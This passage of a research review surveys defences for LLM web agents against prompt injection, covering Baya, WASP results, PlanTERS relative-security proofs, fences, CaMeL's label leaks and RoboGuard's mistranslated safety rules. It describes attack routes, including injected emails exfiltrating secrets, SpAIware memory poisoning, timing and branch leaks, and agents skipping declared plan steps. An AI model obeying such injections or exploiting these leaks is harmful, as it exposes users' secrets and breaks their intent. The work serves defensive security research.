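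Writing real code seems to help. Many shopping tasks involve going through pages of results, looking up identifiers and ranking items, which was awkward in JSON. This is some evidence against small plan languages like SPA's, at least for web tasks, although such plans are easier to check. But the two versions of Baya differ in more than format, since the current one uses nearly seven times as many tokens.

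Testing the code probably helps too. In one task, a user wanted a customer's completed orders and total spending over four months. The reactive agent filtered the orders by date and status but not by customer, so it reported someone else's orders. Baya included all three conditions and tested the query before running it.

The second gain is also uneven. The forum accounted for only 106 of the 581 tasks but about 70% of Baya's lead over the reactive agent with the functions. On the other three sites combined, Gemini did slightly better as that reactive agent than with Baya (77.1% to 76.6%), and GPT-5.6 Luna did clearly better (76.4% to 70.5%). Baya was far ahead on those sites only with Claude. This may be partly because some tasks are easier to do on the page than through the functions. A person can reorder an item by clicking "Reorder", while a program using the shop's functions has to find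 the old order, create a cart, add the item, fill in the shipping and billing details and submit the order.

The functions didn't help the reactive agent on the forum, where it completed about 42% of the tasks with them and 43% without. Chow and colleagues suggest that reactive agents may mix browser actions and function calls inconsistently, but this doesn't fully explain why the functions helped on the other sites and not on the forum.

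All these scores come from favourable conditions. Chow and colleagues knew which tasks the interfaces had to support and added functions to fill the gaps. They also left out 42 ambiguous or impossible tasks and all 31 multi-site tasks. WebArena Verified normally checks some tasks by looking for particular browser requests. Baya doesn't make those requests, so the researchers checked the answer or the final state of the site instead. They let the reactive agents pass under either method, which seems fair, but the scores are not comparable with other results on the benchmark.

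### Time, money and a cheaper interface

Baya averaged 327 seconds and $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for the reactive agent with the functions, and 60 seconds and $0.16 for the one with only a browser. Most of Baya's extra time goes into writing and testing the program. An agent that saved its programs could reuse them for similar requests, which might save much of that time and money, but the measurements don't include any reuse. They also exclude the work of building the interfaces.

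Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, object to that work and propose a lighter method. Their agent remains reactive, but software replaces the untrusted parts of each page with labelled placeholders, as Secure-CUA does with screenshots. If the agent needs information from a hidden part, it asks a quarantined model, which can reply only with a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. On the three sites they labelled by hand, 15 to 30 rules per site were enough to identify all the untrusted regions.

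On GitLab with Claude Sonnet 4.6, this agent completed 75.3% of the tasks and Baya completed 92.9%. By Chow and colleagues' figures, the agent also cost much more than Baya, at $4.01 per task. But Nikolić and colleagues found that hiding content raised an agent's cost by at most 84% on ten websites they had built themselves, so much of the $4.01 may come from the underlying browser agent. If an agent visits a website only occasionally, writing 30 rules could be a better use of time than building a complete set of functions.

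### Zero successful attacks on WASP

On WASP's GitLab and forum attacks, the reported attack success rate was 0% for Baya, 16.2% for the reactive agent with the functions and 25.5% for the reactive agent with only a browser. These figures count every case in which the injected text diverted the agent, even if the attack then failed. When Chow and colleagues counted only attacks that reached their goal, the rate for the browser-only agent was also 0% with all three models. The rate for the agent with the functions was 0% in every combination of model and site except DeepSeek V4 Flash on the forum, where 5.6% of attacks succeeded.

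The test therefore shows that Baya avoids a diversion that reactive agents are prone to, but it provides little evidence of how much harm Baya prevents. The test was also easy for Baya to pass, because a program can do WASP's simple user tasks without sending any of the page to a model. The design should produce a result of zero, so a higher result would have revealed a serious fault in how the researchers built Baya.

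WASP's attacks are also fixed texts. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well against fixed attacks failed up to half the time once the attacker could revise the text. Those defences mostly rely on a model to resist or recognise an injection. Baya doesn't, so it is unlikely to fail in the same way. An attacker who studied Baya would more likely target the error reports, the functions or the values that a program uses, which WASP doesn't test directly.

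A harder test could assume that the injection has worked. *ceLLMate* (2025) tested whether its restrictions on a browser agent's web requests blocked WASP's 12 GitLab attacks, using scripts that carried out the attacks directly, as a fully compromised agent would. An equivalent test of Baya could let the attacker choose every answer from the quarantined model and every value from the site.

Baya also sometimes failed at WASP's simple user tasks. With Claude on the forum, it completed 61.1% of them, while the reactive agent with the functions completed 91.7%. No attack diverted either agent in this setting. With DeepSeek on GitLab, Baya completed half of the user tasks.

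Chow and colleagues aim to provide only control-flow integrity. They exclude "outcome manipulation", in which an attacker changes the result without adding an action. Such attacks can still be serious. Piet and colleagues describe an agent that approves a proposed code change if a quarantined model judges it valid, so an attacker who misleads that model can get harmful code approved.

### Three classes of task

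Piet and colleagues sort web tasks by how much a program needs to learn from a model while it runs.

| Class | What happens during the run | Example | Share of WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Ordinary code does everything | Add the highest-rated headphones under $200 to the cart | 81% |
| Safe with influence | A quarantined model interprets some content, but the program stays fixed | Summarize the reviews of the best-rated headphones | 19% |
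| Replan-needed | The agent takes its next steps from what it reads | Complete all the action items in my emails | None |

"Safe" here means safe from prompt injection. The headphones task is in this class, but false reviews can still change which pair the user gets. In the second class, an attacker can also mislead the quarantined model. For example, if the user asks an agent to delete negative reviews, a critic could word a review so that the model classifies it as positive.

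The percentages come from people reading the tasks, and no agent attempted them. For each task, a labeller decided whether someone could write a suitable program using only the user's request and the website's documentation. One person labelled each site's tasks, and all six labellers then discussed the labels until they agreed. We therefore can't tell how often independent labellers would have agreed, and the labellers were working on a paper that argues for compile-and-execute. The analysis covers 860 tasks rather than the benchmark's usual 812, perhaps because tasks that involve two sites are counted twice.

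The most important assumption is that every website has a complete and trusted interface, but few do. All 129 forum tasks are compatible with a fixed program under this assumption, but Postmill's existing interface supports only a third of them. Piet and colleagues conclude that missing interfaces are the main obstacle to secure web agents. Baya's results partly support this, since adding functions by hand made the forum tasks feasible.

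Baya's programs needed a quarantined model less often than the labels suggest. On the four sites Baya covers, the labellers put about 16% of tasks in the second class, but only 2% of Baya's programs called a model. Another 17% used software that matches similar strings of text, which may have replaced some of the judgement the labellers expected. The planner can also settle some questions in advance. If a user asks for directions to the city with the Liberty Bell, a planner that knows this is Philadelphia can write the name into the program.

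Even a task that suits a fixed program can fail if the planner doesn't foresee a problem. In one of Piet and colleagues' examples, the program searches for a project called "COVID location tracker" and finds nothing because the project's description doesn't include the word "tracker". The program then fails because it has no broader search to try.

### "Do whatever my boss's email says"

Suppose the user asks an agent to find the latest email from their boss and follow its instructions. The planner can write a program that finds the email, but it can't write the rest in advance, because the boss might want a report, a meeting or a refund for a customer. If the program sends the email to a model and runs whatever actions the model proposes, it becomes a reactive agent again. An attacker who can get text into that email would then control the agent's next actions.

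A planner could let a quarantined model choose from a list of likely tasks, as Costa and colleagues suggest for FIDES. But an attacker could still influence the choice, and the boss could easily ask for something that isn't on the list. If the agent trusted the boss as a source, it could plan from the email itself. That is safe only if the boss wrote the whole email, and people often forward messages from strangers.

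The safest solution is to involve the user again. Chow and colleagues suggest that Baya could stop, explain the problem and let the user make a new request. If the email asks for last month's sales report, the user can request that report, and Baya can write a program for it. Piet and colleagues suggest switching, if the user agrees, to a reactive agent that can only read or that needs approval for each change. Both options protect the user by having them do some of the work they wanted to delegate.

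The finding that no WebArena task needs replanning is weak evidence of how often an assistant that handles email would need to replan. WebArena's six sites are a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, GitLab, a map and Wikipedia. None is an inbox, where other people's messages often contain instructions for the user.

*AgentDyn* goes to the other extreme, requiring all 60 of its tasks to need planning during the run and to include at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. But its definition of such planning is broader than replan-needed. In a task that *SecPO* (2026) reproduces, the user asks an agent to check the rating of some shoes bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, buy a different pair of running shoes for no more than $100. A program could do this with one `if` statement. Baya could also handle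 some of the helpful instructions, since the documentation for a checkout function can say that the user must be logged in. The designers chose the tasks in both benchmarks, so neither measures how often people ask an agent to follow someone else's instructions.

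## PlanTERS: proofs about agents with fixed plans

A score of zero on WASP or AgentDojo covers only the attacks in the test. A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has tried, but only under stated assumptions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) offers such proofs for agents that fix their plans before reading anything untrusted. Dongol calls the framework PlanTERS, short for "Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security".

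In PlanTERS, a trusted planner writes the plan and trusted software runs it. A language model does the steps that need one, such as summarizing an email, but it might obey an instruction injected into that email and call a tool that the plan doesn't use. A monitor allows or denies every tool call and every untrusted read. The proofs concern confidentiality, meaning whether an injection lets an attacker learn the user's secrets.

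### Why noninterference is too strict

The classic definition of confidentiality is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that what an attacker observes never depends on the user's secrets. A system violates it if the attacker sees any difference between two runs in which the attacker does the same things but the secrets differ.

Suppose a user wants an assistant to answer meeting requests by sending the times the user is free. An attacker can also request a meeting, and the reply they get will differ depending on the user's calendar. Doing what the user asked therefore makes the assistant fail the test.

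One remedy is declassification, in which a policy lists what the agent may release, but someone has to write that policy for each task. In a related approach, Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in their language and let a program make exceptions through an explicit endorsement, which a reviewer can find in the code. Endorsing data as trusted does not weaken the guarantee about secrets.

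Obeying an injection also does not always make an agent insecure. If an attacker's email contains the instruction "send me the user's free times" and the assistant follows it, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol uses relative security, a definition from research on processor flaws such as Spectre. To save time, a processor guesses which branch a program will take and runs ahead. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces left in its cache can reveal secrets. *Relative Security* (Derrick, Dongol and colleagues, 2025) compares this processor with one that never guesses. The guessing processor is relatively secure if every leak it has is also possible on the other one. In one example, a wrong guess reveals the first entry in a list, but this adds no new leak because the attacker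 could have obtained the same entry with a different, valid input.

For agents, the comparison is with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Let r₁ and r₂ be two runs with secrets s₁ and s₂. The runs leak the pair (s₁, s₂) if

A(r₁) = A(r₂) and O(r₁) ≠ O(r₂),

where A is the untrusted text the attacker supplies and O is what the attacker observes. In other words, the attacker does the same thing in both runs and can tell the secrets apart. An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can leak every pair that the real agent can. Both agents must start with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker may send them different text.

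The reference agent's behaviour serves as the release policy, so nobody has to write one. But a leak in the plan itself then doesn't count against the agent. For example, if a user asks the agent to send a schedule to the address in the meeting notes, and an attacker puts a false address there, the reference agent also sends the schedule to that address, so the attack adds no leak by this definition. A designer has to check separately what the plan can disclose. Dongol proves that any limit on what the reference agent discloses also applies to a relatively secure agent.

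Comparing secrets in pairs can hide a large leak. Suppose the plan lets an attacker guess a PIN once and learn whether the guess is right, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole PIN. The attacker could tell any two PINs apart on the reference agent by guessing one of them, so the real agent passes, although it reveals far more in a single run. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the text sent to the reference agent can't depend on the secret. The fence theorem below meets this standard.

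### A summary, a meeting reply and a reset code

Dongol's simplest example is an agent that reads the user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary of the email. The agent can also fetch web pages. An attacker wrote the email, which contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site with the account number in the web address. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker receives the number. The plan doesn't include fetching a page, so the reference agent reveals nothing to the attacker. The real agent isn't relatively secure, because it can reveal more than the reference agent does.

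The fix is a fence, a rule that makes the monitor withdraw certain tools when the agent reads untrusted text. With a fence on the web tool, the model can still try to fetch the page, but the monitor denies the call, so the attacker sees nothing.

In another example, the user lets the agent send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker's email says "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the model follows the instruction. The reference agent would not send the calendar in response to this email, but because it would send the same calendar in response to a genuine request, the real agent passes even though it broke the user's rule.

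Now suppose the agent also has a password reset code from another task, and the attacker asks for that too. The agent fails, because no email could make the reference agent send the code. The pass in the calendar example therefore applies only to that example's injection.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

A fence on email would stop an assistant from answering the messages it reads. User approval can avoid this, but its security depends on what the user approves.

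Dongol considers an agent that repeatedly reads an email, gets the user's approval for a reply and sends it. In one version, the approval lets the agent use the send tool once, with any content. If the model follows an injected instruction after the user approves but before the plan sends the reply, it can send private data to the attacker. This uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the approved reply.

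In the other version, the approval covers only the exact reply. An injected call can succeed only if it sends the same text, so the attacker receives nothing that the user didn't approve. Dongol proves that this version is relatively secure against any injection that uses the send tool, as long as the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever and the attacker can't see timing.

A small leak remains if the attacker can see when messages are sent. An injected call to send private data fails if the data differs from the approved reply, and the reply goes out at its usual step. If the two are identical, the call succeeds and the same message arrives one step early, so the attacker can learn whether the private data matches the reply.

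The proof treats the user's approval as trusted, so it doesn't address the tired user who approves a reply without reading it.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that applies a similar rule to real tools. The system records the exact action, its effect and the state of the environment in a manifest, and gives permission for that manifest only. The permission can be used only once and becomes invalid if any of these later changes. In 400 coding runs, the system allowed no unauthorized actions, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. Of the other 169 runs, 73 produced output that the software couldn't parse, 61 received no authorization for their effects, and 35 took an authorized action but didn't complete the task.

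### The fence theorem

Dongol proves that a fence makes an agent relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

- The monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call when the agent first reads untrusted text.
- Nothing restores those tools later.
- Each injection is a single tool call.
- The secrets and the monitor's responses don't affect when the model obeys an injection.
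- The attacker sees the content and order of the allowed calls to certain tools, but not their timing, and sees no refused calls.

The theorem makes no assumption about how well the model resists injections. The model may treat any text it has read as an instruction and put anything from the agent's memory in the call. For an agent that may run forever, the theorem also requires that the model not obey injections endlessly, because the plan would then never continue.

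To see why the theorem holds, imagine running the real agent and the reference agent side by side with the same inputs. Before the first untrusted read, the real agent's model has nothing to obey, so the two agents do the same things. The read itself withdraws the tools. After that, the real agent can take two kinds of step:

1. If it takes the next step of the plan, the reference agent takes the same step. Both monitors are in the same state, so they give the same answer.
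2. If it makes an injected call, the monitor denies it. The agent's memory and the monitor's state stay the same, the attacker sees nothing, and the reference agent simply waits.

The attacker therefore sees the same messages in the same order from both agents. If two runs of the real agent let the attacker tell two secrets apart, the matching runs of the reference agent do too.

### What fails without each condition

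The fence has to come before the model reads untrusted content, because an injection can add a leaking call at any point after that. Suppose the plan reads an email, then a secret, and only then withdraws the send tool. An injection in the email can send the secret just before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool between the two reads isn't enough either, because the injected call could send private data that was already in memory. For Spectre, by contrast, Derrick and colleagues recommend placing a fence as late as possible so that the processor can keep executing speculatively.

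Restoring a tool can also undo the protection. In one example, an agent posts a private report to the user's workspace each day and then reads an email. Each new report restores the send tool, but the model's context still contains the previous day's email. The model can then follow instructions in that email and send the new report to the attacker. Dongol solves this by restoring tools only at the start of a new session, after clearing the model's context.

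An injection that can run a whole program may not need to call a tool. Suppose the plan reads a secret and an attacker's email, then sends the email back to its sender. The injected program can replace the stored email with the secret, which the plan then sends to the attacker. Running injected programs in a sandbox that discards their changes prevents this, but reads must also be restricted. Otherwise, a program could open one of two web pages depending on the secret, and whoever runs those pages could see which one it opened.

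Visible refusals can also leak information. In another example, a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool. An injection makes the model call that tool, and an error message that the attacker can see then reveals the setting.

If the attacker can see timing, Dongol's proof also requires that the secrets have no effect on which steps the plan takes.

### What the proofs say about CaMeL's design

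The fence theorem is most relevant to agents in which the same model reads untrusted text and can call tools. CaMeL's quarantined model has no tools, so an injection can't make it call one. An injection can still make the model return a wrong answer, a problem Dongol studies separately.

In one example, the plan gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks it to write a reply, and then sends that reply. Without labels, an injection in the email can make the model quote the notes. With labels like CaMeL's, the monitor blocks the reply because the model had access to the notes while writing it. The agent with labels is relatively secure whatever the quarantined model does, but it can't send legitimate replies.

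Labels on data can miss a leak through a branch. Suppose the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so either passes the label check. If an injection makes the answer depend on the notes, the number reveals something about them. This agent isn't relatively secure, although it would satisfy the explicit secrecy that FIDES guarantees.

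CaMeL also has a strict mode that labels values according to the conditions that control them. Dongol doesn't model this mode. Garby and colleagues found that it can still fail, because CaMeL changes a variable's label only when an assignment runs. If a secret makes the program skip the assignment, the variable keeps its public label even though its value now reveals the secret. Software outside the interpreter can also retry a blocked program, and an attacker might use repeated attempts to learn a secret one bit at a time.

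### Checking the proofs and the real system

Dongol's proofs are written in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a formal proof. They are about 31,600 lines long and build on an earlier library, also called *Relative Security*, which provides the definition and general proof methods. Dongol produced the theorems and proofs with help from Claude Code, and compared the paper's definitions and theorems with their Isabelle versions. Because Isabelle checked every proof, a mistake is more likely to be in how the definitions describe real agents than in the reasoning.

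Of the 25 example agents, ten are relatively secure, nine leak, and six give different results depending on assumptions such as whether the attacker can see refused calls. Eight of the ten secure results cover only the attacks in the example, although the fence theorem extends two of those eight to every attack that meets the theorem's conditions.

The security result for one agent is narrow. The agent is allowed to fetch only a newsletter from an approved web address, and it is secure against the two attacks in the example. But another injection could make it fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and try a forbidden address otherwise, so whether the fetch happens reveals something about the secret. Dongol's definition for an attacker who can't see timing may miss this leak, because it compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between reads.

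To apply the theorems to a working agent, its developers would have to ensure that:

- trusted software runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change a step;
- every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor, one request at a time;
- untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read;
- a refused request has no effect that the attacker can see;
- the attacker can't observe the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps;
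- a new session removes everything the model retains from untrusted text;
- outsiders can't write to sources that the agent treats as trusted.

Ordinary features can break these assumptions. Showing the user a reply may load an image from the attacker's server, and the attacker can observe that request. Long-term memory can also break them. In SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT reported in 2024, a malicious page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory. ChatGPT loaded that instruction into later conversations and leaked the user's messages through the web addresses of images. A fence that restored tools in each new session would not have stopped this unless it also treated the saved memory as untrusted.

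The proofs are also about a mathematical model of an agent, and nobody has proved that a particular product matches that model. *PerMIT* has a similar gap between its machine-checked model and the system described in the paper. Garby and colleagues narrow the gap by proving their theorems about the interpreter that runs the agent and calls the language model.

An agent that meets every assumption could still fail in ways the theorems don't cover. Dongol assumes the planner has written the right plan. An injection that makes the agent delete tomorrow's appointments may reveal nothing to the attacker, in which case it doesn't violate relative security. Malicious tools are also outside the main scope, though Dongol models some attacks through tool descriptions by treating the descriptions as untrusted text. The theorems don't apply to reactive agents, which have no fixed plan for a reference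 agent to follow.

### An agent that does nothing also passes

A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so neither agent can complete a call and the attacker learns nothing. Dongol notes that designers must check task completion separately, but the paper includes no tests of how many tasks a fence would block.

The loss could be large. To send John today's schedule, an agent has to read a calendar that strangers can add to and then send an email. A fence that withdraws the email tool when the agent reads the calendar would block the task. Dongol describes a similar problem with a reported attack on GitHub agents, in which an attacker filed an issue that made an agent publish private data in a pull request (a proposed code change). A fence on pull requests would stop the attack but might also stop the agent from submitting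 a fix the user wanted.

Narrower tools might help. If the agent had a separate send tool for each recipient, a fence could withdraw all of them except the one that emails John. The theorem would then cover injections that try to make the agent call the withdrawn tools, but not injections that make it send John something extra.

Adding a restriction can make a passing agent fail. Suppose the plan emails a report to the attacker, and an injection makes the agent reveal the same report through a web request. The agent passes because the plan already discloses the report. If the monitor then blocks email, the reference agent no longer reveals the report but the injected agent still does, so the agent fails. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent that passes will still pass after each new restriction.

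### Four kinds of integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, propose a broader standard that also covers harmful actions, distorted decisions and malicious tools. They compare an agent to a compiler, which translates a program into machine code and must preserve its meaning. In the same way, they argue, an agent's actions should preserve the user's intent even under attack. They divide this requirement into four properties, and a fixed plan helps with some more than others:

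| Property | Requirement | What a fixed plan contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Integrity | Every action comes from an authenticated user's instruction | Stops untrusted text from adding actions |
| Data Flow Integrity | Data goes only where its source permits | Makes data flows explicit, but needs labels and policies to check them |
| Judgment Integrity | Irrelevant text can't change the agent's decisions | Helps only when ordinary code can make the decision |
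| Tool Integrity | Each tool does only what it declares | Nothing |

Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully enforcing Instruction Integrity and Data Flow Integrity, meaning that it provably enforces them, and as not providing the other two properties. They rate DRIFT's protection for the first two as partial because it relies on a model's judgement. The full rating seems too generous for CaMeL's data flow protection. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL has no comparable proof, and its developers describe formalizing it as future work. The leaks through branches are also data flow failures.

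Judgment Integrity is harder to enforce because the agent often has to read untrusted text to make a decision. Qu and colleagues define it as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where J is the agent's decision, q is the user's request, d is the data it must read and δ is added text that doesn't change the correct answer. If an agent is reviewing a scientific paper, for example, adding a sentence in which the paper praises itself shouldn't raise its score. A fixed plan can stop the paper from making the agent send an email, but it can't stop the praise from influencing the review.

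Tool Integrity matters most when users install tools written by strangers. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 agent skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. A sandbox like ACE's only partly enforces Tool Integrity.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties together are enough, because each way of corrupting the agent's decisions, calls or tools violates one of them. The false three o'clock meeting seems to be an exception, since all four properties could hold and John would still receive a false schedule. The agent reads the calendar and emails John as the user asked, the schedule goes only to John, and the tools work properly. The false entry is also relevant text, because an accurate summary of the calendar would include it.

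## Whether the plan says what the user meant

Dongol's proofs assume that the planner has written the right plan. But a plan that no attacker can change may still be wrong. Suppose an employee tells an agent, "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." Three things can go wrong without any attack:

- **Missing information:** the request doesn't give the new meeting time, so the planner has to find it or guess.
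- **Wrong translation:** the planner may limit the new fare to $200 when the employee meant that it could be up to $200 higher than the old one.
- **Unfaithful execution:** the agent may book a flight without checking the company's travel policy, although the plan includes that step.

CaMeL's interpreter would not skip the policy check, but it would apply the wrong fare limit exactly as written.

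### Separate fields for goal, evidence, procedure and authority

The rebooking request comes from Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*. They propose that an agent turn such a request into a typed object, a structured record in which each field holds a particular kind of value. The record has four parts, which they call contracts:

| Part | What it settles | Rebooking example |
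|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the user wants | Arrive before the meeting starts, in the same cabin unless someone approves a change |
| Evidence | Which information the agent may rely on | The current travel policy, the current booking, and flight availability less than 15 minutes old |
| Procedure | How the agent may do it | Fetch the booking, check the policy, compare flights and hold a fare |
| Authority | What the agent may do without asking | Rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin for at most 200 more |

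Each part can be wrong even when the others are correct. An agent might find the ideal flight but rely on an outdated travel policy, or do everything else correctly but lack the authority to buy an international ticket. With separate fields, the employee could set the arrival time and the travel department could set the fare limit.

The goal also includes the rule "ask" for a missing meeting time. The three approved sources, which don't include email from the vendor, would not normally contain the new time, so the agent should ask the employee. This also protects against a forged email with a false time.

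But the rule works only if the field stays empty, because a typed object can expose missing information but can't detect a plausible wrong value. If the model that writes the record fills in the old meeting time, the software finds a valid value and doesn't ask the user.

Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions an agent may take alone its delegation envelope. An action a is in the envelope if

σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a),

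where the four conditions come from the goal, evidence, procedure and authority, and ∧ means "and". At the edge of the envelope the agent asks, and outside it the agent refers the decision to someone else or stops. Some conditions depend on a model's judgement, so Armesto and Kolb suggest requiring more certainty for more serious actions. They also want checks on whole sequences, because a company may let someone draft a payment and let them approve payments, but not let them do both for the same payment.

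Their own example shows how hard it is to write complete rules. A domestic flight in a different cabin for 100 more meets neither the rule for acting alone nor the rule for referring the decision. The goal requires approval for a change of cabin, so a sensible agent would probably ask, but the authority field alone doesn't cover the case.

Armesto and Kolb propose the typed object and support it with a worked example and an argument, but report no experiment. They predict that when a request is unclear, settling the missing part will help more than giving the model extra time to think. To test this, they suggest changing one part of a task at a time and comparing ordinary agents, agents with more computing time and agents with typed records. Both authors are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops two systems that the paper uses as illustrations.

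### Safety rules with the wrong meaning

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about wrong translations. It reports tests of several safety checks on plans that a language model writes for a robot. One of them, RoboGuard, uses a model to translate general safety principles into formal rules for the current room. Ordinary software then checks the robot's plan against those rules. COBRA is similar in that its planner writes limits that proxies enforce.

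The harmful requests in these tests were in the user's own instructions, not in injected prompts. RoboGuard failed to block harmful plans for 4 of 70 instructions in one set and 9 of 97 in another. Taheri and colleagues traced each failure to an incorrectly generated specification.

In one case, the instruction was to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's model wrote this rule:

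G(!switchoff(oven))

G means "at all times" and ! means "not", so the rule forbids the robot from turning the oven off, although the danger was leaving it on. The software applied the rule correctly and approved the plan.

In another case, the instruction was to move a carbon monoxide detector off its power outlet. The generated rules forbade switching the detector off but not removing it. They also required the robot to leave it on a closet shelf, so the attacker's goal became a safety requirement.

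Attackers who could read the generated rules got harmful plans past RoboGuard for 7 of the 70 instructions, compared with 4 for attackers who couldn't. These tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model doesn't necessarily make RoboGuard safer, since with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, harmful plans passed for 7 of the 70 instructions even when attackers couldn't read the rules. Taheri and colleagues wrote the set of 97 instructions themselves and were promoting a rival system, RuleGraph, which let no harmful plan through. Their explanation of why RoboGuard failed is probably more useful than the exact failure rates. That explanation is also consistent with RoboGuard's own guarantee, which holds only if the specification is correct.

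RuleGraph checks the individual parts of the instruction, the goal it derives from them and the finished plan, so a later check can catch an earlier mistake. It withholds the planner's explanation of why the plan is safe from the model that checks the plan. PlanGuard's checking model does read the agent's reasoning, so a false justification there may mislead it.

### Lists, checklists, pseudocode and prose

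The form of a plan might affect how well an agent carries it out. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) compared four forms on WebArena: a numbered list of subgoals, an unordered checklist of requirements, pseudocode (an informal program for people to read) and a narrative paragraph.

The test set was 158 hard tasks chosen from a pool of 381. An agent without a separate planner had attempted every task in the pool with five different models, five times per model, and had failed all 25 attempts on these 158. A planner wrote one plan for each task from the user's request and a screenshot of the starting page. A second model, the executor, read the plan and could take up to 30 actions. Three models served in both roles, which gave nine pairs, and each pair attempted every task five times with each form.

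The table shows the percentage of hard tasks solved at least once in five attempts, averaged over the three planners.

| Executor | List | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.6 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 8.7 |

No form of plan was best for every pair of planner and executor. Checklists did best when Qwen executed the plan, whichever model wrote it. On average, the nine pairs solved 6.3% of the tasks with narratives, 6.0% with lists, 6.0% with checklists and 5.1% with pseudocode. The choice of executor made a larger difference than the form. The best single result was 10.7%, from lists that GPT-4.1 mini wrote for Gemini, but on tasks this pair solved at least once, it succeeded in only 47% of its attempts.

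Zambrano and colleagues conclude that the form of a plan significantly affects success, but their 95% intervals support only a weaker claim. Comparing the four forms with one another within each of the nine pairs gives 54 comparisons, and the intervals overlap or touch in 46 of them. Three of the eight clear differences come from one pair, in which pseudocode did worse than every other form. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two forms are equally good, but a few of the published rates fall outside their own intervals, so small differences deserve little weight.

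The study also can't show how much planning helped. Zambrano and colleagues credit planning with every success on the hard tasks, because the agent without a planner had failed them all. But that agent was still solving new tasks as they added attempts, and the number it had never solved fell from 188 after one round to 158 after five. With a few more rounds, it might have solved some of the rest.

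Too much detail in a plan can hurt performance on easy tasks. When a plan told the executor to look for an exact word or section, the executor sometimes failed because the page used a different one. The set had only 14 tasks, and most combinations still solved them all.

Letting an agent rewrite its plan at every step caused other problems. When asked to reduce a product's price by 10%, one such agent calculated the new price correctly, but instead of saving it, the agent kept reducing the price until it ran out of steps.

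The executor in this study could ignore the plan because the pseudocode was only text in its prompt. The low score is therefore weak evidence about programs like CaMeL's, which an interpreter runs.

### Plans that agents write and don't follow

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents depart from a plan in their prompt. A model wrote a plan, and a reactive agent running on the same model received the plan and the task. Software then checked whether the agent had carried out the plan's steps in order, allowing other actions in between. The tasks came from WebArena, ALFWorld, Mind2Web (recorded web tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs).

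| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

On three of the four sets, most runs skipped or reordered at least one step. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, depending on the model, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

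These percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 ALFWorld runs, the software's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two judges agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35. Evidently, it can be hard to tell whether an agent followed a plan written in ordinary language.

Departing from the plan isn't always a mistake, since the agent may have learned something that made a step unnecessary. But departures matter a great deal for security and to anyone who approved the plan. If an employee approves a plan that checks the travel policy before booking, a reactive agent with that plan in its prompt may still book first. An interpreter that executes the plan can enforce the order.

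Oota and colleagues also built programs that carry out a plan's structure. Their largest improvement was on ALFWorld, where DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% with the plan in the prompt to 92% with a program. But that program tried several plans and kept the best result, which an agent that books travel can't do if each attempt buys a ticket.

A program that followed one fixed plan, a design closer to CaMeL or Baya, had mixed results. With DeepSeek, success rose from 48% to 56% on ALFWorld but fell from 47% to 37% on WebArena. A program that follows its plan exactly also carries out the plan's mistakes, and the agent can't work around them.

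Another model rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 for quality. The ratings hardly predicted which tasks would succeed, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.18, so a plan can look good and still fail. The correlations may be low partly because most plans received high ratings.

### What people notice when they review a plan

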